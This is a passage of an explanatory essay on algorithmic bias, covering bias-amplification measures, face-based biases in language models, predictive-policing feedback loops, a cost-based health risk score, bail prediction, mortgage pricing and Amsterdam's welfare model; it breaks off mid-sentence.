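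Wang and Russakovsky later found faults in the formula. In the object data, 56% of the people pictured with ovens were men, so the formula treated ovens as a male object. But about 71% of all the people in the data were men, so ovens were associated with women. When the program exaggerated that association, the formula recorded a reduction in bias.

It also failed to distinguish between wrongly predicting a keyboard because a picture shows a man and wrongly predicting a man because it shows a keyboard. Men's share of the people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The program detected too few keyboards in pictures of men, but it labelled too many of the people at keyboards as men, so a developer would need to repair or remove the part that recognises gender.

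Wang and Russakovsky therefore measured each direction separately. To find out how far a person's group affects the predicted task, they calculate

Δ = P(program predicts task | group) − P(task | group)

where P(task | group) is the share of that group's images that really show the task. They reverse the sign if the group and the task occur together less often than chance would predict, and then average over all the pairs. For the other direction, they swap the task and the group.

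The program labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. After the researchers moved the cut-off so that the totals matched, the amplification that the old formula measured for objects fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Some amplification is evidently easy to correct if somebody checks for it.

Hall and colleagues built a test in which they could set the strength of the bias. They sorted pictures into two classes and inverted more of the pictures in one class than in the other, so that inversion stood in for a social group. Inversion was easier for a network to detect than the object in the picture. Early in training, the network relied on inversion because that was the fastest way to reduce its errors, and amplification was high. Amplification fell as the network learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers made the class easier to detect than the group, the network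 reduced the bias early in training.

Amplification also depended on the size of the network. Small networks amplified the bias strongly, presumably because they could learn little beyond the easy clue. Medium-sized networks amplified it least, and amplification rose again in the largest networks, which could use both clues to become more confident. Hall and colleagues also varied a setting that keeps a network simple, and the value that gave the best accuracy was not the one that gave the least amplification. A developer who tuned this setting only for accuracy would therefore unintentionally accept some extra bias.

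### No amplification, but unequal errors

A system can pass all these tests and still burden one group more than another. Here is an invented example with two groups of 1,000 defendants and a score that marks some of them as likely to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People marked high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Marked high risk and reoffend | 350 | 140 |
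| Marked high risk but do not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked | 150 of 500 = 30% | 60 of 800 = 7.5% |

The gap between the groups is 30 points in both the outcomes and the predictions, so amplification is zero. In both groups, 70% of the people marked high risk reoffend. But a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly marked high risk in group A as in group B. Group A has more people marked high risk and fewer non-reoffenders, so the mistaken marks fall on a larger share of its non-reoffenders.

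Wang and Russakovsky found that COMPAS's amplification of bias between two racial groups was close to zero at almost every cut-off, but the groups' false alarm rates differed widely at all realistic cut-offs.

### Tests on language models

Recent tests on language models often use human judgement as the baseline, because the relevant patterns in the training text are hard to count. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed models pairs of computer-generated faces that differed in how competent they look to people. Such impressions have little or no basis in fact. GPT-4o picked the competent-looking face in 87.8% of 600 trials, compared with an estimated 62.7% for people. The figures for three newer models were 94.3% for GPT-5, 95.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the difference between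 Claude and GPT-4o was not significant. When the researchers asked whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to fund and who should manage their pension, GPT-4o chose the competent-looking person 75% of the time and GPT-5 97%.

Lehr and colleagues estimated the human figure by converting people's ratings of individual faces into choices, and they present the comparison as a demonstration, not a precise measurement. People's answers also differ from one another much more than a model's repeated answers do. The features the researchers varied explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but under 4% in people's. A model with the average person's prejudice and less random variation would also pick the expected face more often, though the effect on an applicant it keeps passing over would be much the same.

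*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), a commentary co-written by two of the same researchers, goes further and argues that bias intensifies from one generation of models to the next. The face experiments offer only one direct comparison between generations, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and companies have released newer models since. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested how models treat politicians, countries and companies, found slightly more bias in newer Qwen models than in older ones of the same size. It also found more bias in larger models, but less in models further trained to follow instructions. Most of these differences were very small, so a general trend is possible but not established.

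Models may take up a bias more readily when it agrees with their data. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test in which five language models predicted whether students would pass a course, under instructions that favoured one gender. In mathematics, where female students passed more often, instructions favouring women had an average effect of 0.246 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.095 for instructions favouring men. In Portuguese, where male students passed more often, favouring men had the larger effect. In both subjects, the models mainly became more lenient towards the favoured group rather than harsher towards the other.

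People show a similar asymmetry. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers from their photographs, first alone and then with supposed AI advice. Stereotyped advice made their choices more stereotyped, and advice that went against the stereotypes reversed their usual bias. In an experiment with 191 people, participants took on 46% of the bias in the stereotyped advice but only 29% of the bias in the advice that opposed the stereotypes. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 wrote the advice as short character descriptions. Allan and colleagues supplied the traits and made the advice as one-sided as they could, so the experiments measure how far people follow such advice, not how stereotyped a chatbot's ordinary answers are.

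### From the laboratory to daily use

These experiments show that people can learn a bias from a machine, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary life. Participants judged strangers' faces or invented diseases, usually within a single session and with nothing at stake for anyone else. None of the experiments followed real decisions, such as whom an employer interviews. A doctor or recruiter has more experience, can ask colleagues, and sometimes finds out later who was right, but may also use the same system for years.

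Glickman and Sharot also did not train a second network on the answers of people whom the first had influenced, so their suggestion that small errors snowball goes beyond what they measured. The errors would snowball only if developers trained on such answers without correcting them.

The EU's AI Act relies on human supervisors to catch a system's mistakes in high-risk uses. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning makes people better at this. They repeated the tissue task with 175 students. Those told nothing about the AI's reliability misjudged 29% of the samples on which it was wrong. The figure was 20% for students told that it was right 80% of the time and 13% for those told that it was wrong 20% of the time, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. After the AI was removed, the differences between the groups were no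 longer significant. In a later experiment, people given a general warning still made more mistakes with the AI's help than people who worked without it.

Mixing people and machines does not always make matters worse. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes experiments in which groups passed stories along and revised them. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. Experiments on how opinions spread gave preliminary evidence that mixed networks ended up less polarised.

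## Predictive policing and the data that patrols create

The experiments with faces ended before a second network could learn from people influenced by the first. In policing, this kind of feedback can happen every day. Software forecasts where crime will occur, officers patrol there, and the crimes they record can enter the next forecast. Critics fear that this keeps sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate. Defenders reply that most crime records come from victims who call the police, regardless of where officers patrol.

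The best-known program of this kind is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed and released in 2011. It divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected crime rate in a box at time *t*:

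*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over past incidents, which occurred at times *tᵢ*. Burglars often return to the same area, so each incident raises the expected rate for a while, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. *θ* is the expected number of further crimes one incident sets off, and *ω* is how fast the effect fades. If *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1 per day (invented values), a burglary adds 0.02 expected crimes per day at first and about 0.007 ten days later. Officers receive a map of the boxes with the highest rates for their shift.

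The formula does not use race or income. It also omits unrecorded crimes, so it predicts where the police will record incidents rather than where crimes will happen.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

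They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. The simulated patrols did not yet add to the records, so this result involves no feedback loop. It shows that the algorithm inherited a disparity from its data. Lum and Isaac give no matching figure for the arrests themselves, so it is unclear whether the algorithm enlarged the disparity in the records or only copied it.

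In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm's estimates of crime became steadily more concentrated in the boxes it had already targeted.

PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. It told Mic that it left those crimes out because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. A related objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But a crime report can begin with a victim's call or an officer's search, and only the search depends on where officers go.

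### Balls in an urn

Ensign and colleagues worked out mathematically when such a loop runs away. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every past record from A and a black ball for every one from B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. The assumptions favour the police, since the officer has no prejudice and finds crime at the true rate in both areas.

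Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. The officer ought to split the visits equally, but nothing in the process pushes towards that. If A has 60% of the balls, it gets about 60% of the visits and so about 60% of the new balls. Its share eventually settles at a random value that depends only on the starting balls and the luck of the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 609 balls and 379, the numbers of past incidents in two Oakland areas, the first area would keep getting close to 62% of patrols indefinitely, even if the two had the same crime rate.

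Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If the officer starts by splitting the visits equally, A supplies 47.6% of the new records:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.11) = 0.476

This is also A's true share of the crime, so a system that stopped here would be right. But the new records shift patrols towards B. Once A's share of patrols has fallen to 47.6%, A supplies only 45.2% of new records, which lowers its share of patrols again. Ensign and colleagues proved that the process ends with every patrol in B.

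With rates this close, patrols take a very long time to converge on B. If both areas start with 100 records, A will still be getting about 30% of patrols when B has a million records. Convergence is faster if the gap between the rates is wider or if the system discards old records, as PredPol does. In a simulation using estimated rates of drug use from the two Oakland areas, where each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day, patrols converged over 1,000 days on the busier area, although its correct share was 56.7%.

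### Adding the crimes that residents report

Residents can report crimes in both areas every day, wherever the officer is. Let *a* and *b* be the crime rates in A and B, *w* the weight that the system gives to residents' reports, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to crimes that the officer discovers. Ensign and colleagues assume that both kinds of record follow the true rates. Area A's share of patrols, *x*, stops moving when it equals A's share of new records:

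*x* = [(1 − *w*)*ax* + *wa*] ÷ [(1 − *w*)(*ax* + *b*(1 − *x*)) + *w*(*a* + *b*)]

The solution is

*x* = *ν* − √(*ν*² − *wa* ÷ ((1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*)))

where *ν* = ½ + *w*(*a* + *b*) ÷ (2(1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*)).

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, *ν* is 11 and *x* is 11 − √111, or 0.464. Other weights give these results:

| Weight on residents' reports | Share of the data that comes from patrols | Area A's share of patrols |
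|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 33% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 43.0% |
| 10% | 82% | 37.6% |
| 5% | 91% | 29.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

The runaway result depends on how much of the data comes from patrols. A loses about one point when patrols supply a third of the data and almost 19 when they supply nine tenths.

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and that officers on the scene report about 6%. If patrols supplied 6% of the data in the urn model, A would get 47.5% of patrols, almost exactly its true share. But drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so the lower rows of the table are a better guide to Oakland's drug records.

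Ensign and colleagues are less reassured by residents' reports. They stress that reports reduce the error without removing it, and that the error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is when a forecast is most useful. For the two Oakland areas with equal weights, the formula gives the busier one about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. When they simulated PredPol itself, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many residents' reports.

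### Discounting what patrols find

The correction discards some of the crimes officers discover, and a larger share of them in the area they patrol more. The system keeps each discovery with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols.

Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and the rates are still 10% and 11%. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A appears to have about eight times as much crime. The system then keeps 10% of the discoveries from A, which leaves 9, and 90% of those from B, which leaves 9.9. Area A's share of what remains is 47.6%, which is correct. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

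The correction doesn't change residents' reports, since they don't depend on where the officer went. A police department could apply it without access to the software's inner workings by filtering the data before entering them. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's data this way in a simulation, its forecasts still fluctuated, but around the correct shares. One drawback is that the filter discards most of the discoveries, about 82 of 101 in this example.

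### When residents report unequally

The correction assumes that residents' reports follow the true crime rate. If two areas have equal crime but people in one report it half as often, a system that relies on reports alone will send that area a third of the patrols instead of half. Filtering the officers' discoveries cannot correct this, because the error is in the reports.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated predictive policing in Bogotá. In a survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of victims who reported crimes to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers generated crimes to match the survey, removed the unreported ones, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked 50 one-kilometre squares as hot spots.

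In Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, the model predicted only 20.4% of the actual number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted 126.1% of the actual number. A square in one low-reporting district needed 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy before the model would flag it. The simulation had no patrols to create data, so a feedback loop cannot explain the error.

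Akpinar and colleagues then divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This made the number of hot spots roughly right in most districts, but the model often picked the wrong squares because reports were missing unevenly within each district. Fixing this fully would require a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes the more modest step of flagging areas whose records look unlike those of similar areas, without estimating how much crime the records miss.

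It is also unclear which groups lose out. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults with a Black attacker and a Black victim were reported more often (44%) than those with any other racial pairing (25–33%). Unequal reporting could leave one poor neighbourhood with too many patrols and another with too few.

### Compared with older maps

Before such software, many departments sent officers to "hot spots" on maps of recent crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with two versions of these maps in 300-day simulations of Baltimore. The simulations used eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any of it.

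Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap in police numbers between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But police became more unequally distributed across individual neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with three under maps based on a longer crime history. PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear in a longer run.

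PredPol's method moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, and usually towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crime as the true total and assumed that patrols deter nobody. Their figures are therefore a poor forecast for the real city, but they do show that the older method has feedback problems too.

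### Evidence from real patrols

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol. Every day, the software and an analyst each drew up a map of 20 boxes, and the officers received one of the two at random. They did not know whether the software or the analyst had made it.

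Over 510 test days, the racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the software's days and the analysts' days. Total arrests in each division stayed the same or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on the software's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, because the software's boxes also contained more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

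The trial is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts did. It does not refute the urn model, whose baseline is the true crime rate. The analysts worked for the same department and could draw on its records, so any distortion in those records could have misled them as well as the software. Brantingham and colleagues say their results cannot show whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

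The design could also have hidden a feedback loop. The two kinds of day alternated at random in the same places, so both the software and the analyst could later use crimes recorded on the software's days. A distortion that built up over months would have affected both. The software was also forecasting burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, and under the urn model such data should produce little runaway feedback. Brantingham and colleagues warn that there may be reason for pessimism if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences instead.

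*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) examines more closely how patrols affect the records. In November 2019, a large American police force that used PredPol added two kinds of burglary to its forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes but showed them to no one, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers knew about with similar boxes that they didn't.

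Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30% lower in the boxes that officers saw, with no sign that it had moved to the surrounding streets. But calls about gunshots rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, against an average of just under 0.5, and there was weaker evidence that traffic incidents rose too. The direction of the feedback loop therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, the next forecast will send fewer officers to that box, but if they generate records of gunshots, it will send more. PredPol used calls about gunshots as an input in this city, so at least part of a self-reinforcing loop was present.

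Jabri also found a wider racial gap in arrests. In and around the boxes, arrests of White people for serious violence fell, while those of Black people did not. Arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, also shifted disproportionately towards Black people. The Los Angeles trial could have missed such an effect because it compared two sets of patrolled boxes, whereas Jabri compared patrolled boxes with boxes that got no special attention.

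The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed 5.9 million forecasts that PredPol had made for 38 American cities and counties and left unprotected online. In 32 of these jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the whole jurisdiction. One area of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 forecasts in nearly two years, though PredPol said the police there had misused the software for part of that time.

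The Markup compared the forecasts with population and arrest data, not with an independent measure of crime, so these figures show who lived in the targeted areas but not whether the forecasts were wrong. The Markup concluded that the software at best reproduced existing policing and at worst would reinforce it. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrests in a targeted area were no more common on days with a forecast than on days without one. Officers may often have ignored the maps, in which case the feedback loop could hardly operate.

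PredPol knew of a possible disparity. A 2018 study led by one of its founders found that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company did not adopt the change because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

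### What replaced PredPol, and what the law forbids

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Santa Cruz, another early user in California, banned predictive policing two months later. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells a system for detecting gunshots, hired its engineers and acquired some of its technology.

Other police forces still make such forecasts. The campaign group Liberty says that British police use algorithms to predict where and when crime will happen, who will commit it and who the victims might be. It wants compulsory independent testing and a ban on systems that prove discriminatory.

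Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them or their personality traits. It allows software that helps a human assess a person's involvement in a crime on the basis of objective, verifiable facts. The ban covers predictions about people, so it generally does not apply to programs that predict where crime will happen, as PredPol did. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a broader ban on AI risk profiling, Computer Weekly reported.

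In the United States, some newer systems single out individuals. Laperruque (2026) reports in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search records from licence-plate cameras and flag drivers whose routes look suspicious. Techdirt reported in September 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security also gives citizens' bank records to the units that choose which drivers to stop. If such a system were trained on the results of the stops it prompted, it would have little data on the drivers it never flagged, just as a court that uses pre-trial risk scores has no data on how the defendants it detained would have behaved if released.

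## Health care, bail and lending: what the system is told to predict

Police software forecasts recorded crime because nobody has a record of all crime. American hospitals and insurers made a similar substitution when looking for the patients who most needed extra help. They had detailed records of the cost of each patient's care, so developers built software that predicted cost instead of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one such product worked as designed but selected White patients over sicker Black patients.

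The extra help came from care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems ration them with a risk score. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The tool in the study uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the next year. At the hospital that supplied the data, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme. Doctors received a prompt to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

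### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

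Yet the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. If *R* is the score, *C* the later cost and *H* the number of chronic conditions, then

average *C* given *R*: about the same for Black and White patients

average *H* given *R*: higher for Black patients

Both statements can be true because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to lower trust in the health system, how doctors treat Black patients, and problems with transport, jobs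 and childcare that make it harder to see a doctor.

The error lies in treating cost as a proxy for need, so predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Suppose that a health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients (invented figures). With a cut-off of $8,000, a model that predicts cost perfectly will admit White patients who have at least four conditions, but Black patients only if they have at least five.

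Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. That is a generous estimate of what better software could do, because the simulation used the illnesses patients actually had in the year being predicted, which no software could know in advance.

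Three new models give a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained them in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
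| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, although none of the models used race. The drawback was that this group accounted for somewhat less of the total spending.

Predicting cost made some sense, because one aim of the programmes is to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading products by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care. So even if a health system's only aim was to save money, it might have done better to predict avoidable cost.

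Whether Black patients were under-represented also depends on the baseline. They made up 11.9% of the records and 17.7% of the selected group, so they could look over-represented. They were under-represented only relative to how ill they were. The study also doesn't show that the software did worse than doctors choosing patients without it, because the researchers had no data on such choices.

Doctors could see their patients' records and make exceptions to the scores, but they corrected very little of the disparity. Of the patients who finally enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

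The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then trained the algorithm to predict an index of cost and health instead of cost alone, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Since the training records stayed the same, this is good evidence that the objective caused most of the disparity in the scores. The new index does not address the unequal access to care that made cost a poor guide to illness.

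### Bail decisions in New York

Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the health study, also co-wrote one of the strongest arguments for algorithms, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The paper used hundreds of thousands of New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to test whether software could choose better than judges which defendants to jail before trial. The city's judges make this decision by predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. The algorithm made the same prediction, and the main "crime" figures in the 2018 paper refer to missed court dates. Missed court dates depend less on where police patrol than arrests do, so they avoid some of the problems with crime records.

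The main difficulty was the missing data on whether jailed defendants would have missed court. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge notices that 50 of them have brought family to court and releases those 50, ten of whom miss their next hearing. Of the other 50, 30 would have missed it. The recorded risk of missing a hearing for people of this description is then 20%, but the true risk is 40%. An algorithm trained on these records would release people whom the judge had good reason to jail, and it would seem to do well in a careless simulation.

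Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 in every 100 and a strict judge releases 80, the algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. The later behaviour of both groups is on record, so the researchers can count the missed hearings in each without guessing.

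This method can test only decisions to jail more people than lenient judges do. To estimate the effects of releasing people whom judges had jailed, researchers have to assume how those people would behave, for example that they would act like released defendants with similar records. The headline results depend on such assumptions and are upper limits. The table sets both totals under the judges at 1,000.

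| Who decides | People jailed | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Algorithm, same number jailed | 1,000 | 753 |
| Algorithm, same amount of crime | 581 | 1,000 |

At best, crime would fall by 24.7% or jailing by 41.9%, though a city could also choose smaller reductions in both. Even a third of either reduction would be a substantial gain.

A judge may have aims that the algorithm does not account for, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial inequality. An algorithm that predicts missed hearings better than judges do might therefore do worse by the judges' own standards. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime. They also found that the algorithm could achieve these reductions while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

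That last result required the designers to choose to add a condition on the racial make-up of those jailed, because ranking defendants by risk alone did not shrink the racial gap. The condition gave up little of the reduction in crime, since defendants near the cut-off have almost the same risk. If a court releases ten people with a 31% risk in place of ten with a 29% risk, it should expect only 0.2 more missed hearings.

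Without such a condition, removing race from the data may not prevent discrimination. Later estimates for New York City suggest that even a sophisticated algorithm that was not given defendants' race would discriminate against Black defendants.

### When judges keep the final say

In the simulations the algorithm decides, but in most courts a judge sees its recommendation and can ignore it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the bail study, later discussed an algorithm for New York City that the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency had paid the University of Chicago Crime Lab to develop. How much such a tool achieves depends on which recommendations judges follow, and for which defendants.

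*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants. Some judges also received estimates of how likely the defendants were to reoffend.

| Defendant | Chance of jail without the estimate | Chance of jail with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Without the risk estimate, judges were 13.7 percentage points more likely to jail affluent defendants than poor ones, but with it they were 16.8 points more likely to jail the poor ones. Judges may have treated poverty as a reason for mercy at first, but as a sign of danger once they were thinking about risk. The cases were hypothetical, so the figures may not carry over to real courts, but they show that a risk estimate can change how judges treat rich and poor defendants even if the estimate itself is fair.

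The same paper mentions software that helps pathologists tell types of liver cancer apart. The software made them more accurate when its answer was right and less accurate when its answer was wrong. The pathologists seem to have followed the software too readily, whereas the judges may have used theirs selectively.

None of this shows that judges do better without an algorithm. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Many other judges may make no such mistakes. If so, a tool aimed at the worst predictors might provide much of the benefit.

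### Mortgages

Lenders already use both algorithms and people, so the two can be compared. By 2018, Quicken's online Rocket Mortgage was the largest product by volume in the American mortgage market, according to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*. A loan officer's prejudice, or a borrower's reluctance to haggle face to face, should matter less when software sets the terms.

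Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared the interest rates that Black, Latino and other borrowers paid. Such comparisons are usually complicated by the fact that groups may differ in their risk of default, and American law lets lenders charge for that risk. Bartlett and colleagues therefore studied loans guaranteed by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The guarantor bears most of the cost of a default and sets its fees by published measures of risk. If two borrowers in the same risk category pay different rates, the lender can hardly justify the difference by the risk of default.

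Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than others with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations, for a total of more than $450 million a year. Online ("FinTech") lenders had about the same disparities as traditional lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their disparities were smaller on FHA loans issued between 2009 and 2015, and on FHA refinancing loans in 2018 and 2019. Compared with traditional lenders, the algorithms therefore reproduced the disparity in one part of the market and reduced it in another.

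According to the NBER summary, which covers a 2019 version of the research, the algorithmic lenders also showed no racial gap in whom they rejected. Profit could explain why they treated applicants equally at that stage but not when setting rates. Lenders lose money when they reject sound borrowers and make money when they overcharge borrowers who won't shop around, so an algorithm that maximises profit would tend to reduce those rejections but not the overcharging. If borrowers in some neighbourhoods have fewer lenders to choose from, or compare fewer offers, software could charge them more without any information about race, which would be closer to extraction than to a failure of prediction.

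### Are algorithms easier to check than people?

Mullainathan and Ludwig also helped to write the best-known defence of algorithms as evidence, *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), which argues that discrimination is easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A manager who turns down an applicant can give a plausible reason afterwards and may not know the real one. The makers of an algorithm have to specify what it should predict and from which data, and an investigator with access can examine those choices and run the system again with different inputs. Writing the objective down also exposes conflicts between aims, such as accuracy and equal treatment, that a human decision can leave vague. Kleinberg and colleagues add that these benefits depend on legal requirements, for instance about what organisations must keep and disclose.

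The health case supports the argument, because the researchers could trace the disparity to a single choice and the manufacturer could largely undo it by changing that choice. There is no comparable way to retrain thousands of doctors. But Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the software's inputs, outputs and objective. Companies normally keep such details secret, so outsiders have to infer them.

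Access alone is not enough either, because an audit can find unfairness only in the outcomes the auditor thinks to examine. An auditor who checked whether the scores predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients would have approved the software. The disparity appeared only when someone compared the scores with a different outcome, which required medical records and a reason to doubt that cost was the right measure.

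### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tried to meet these conditions before using an algorithm on welfare applicants. Dutch authorities had a poor record with such systems. In Rotterdam, for example, reporters had found the city's fraud-risk scoring system invasive and biased. Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, was meant to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

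City officials followed the recommended practices for ethical AI and spent a great deal of time and money on them. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* describes an "explainable boosting machine" that used 15 characteristics of an application, none of them officially sensitive. This kind of model works out a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds them up:

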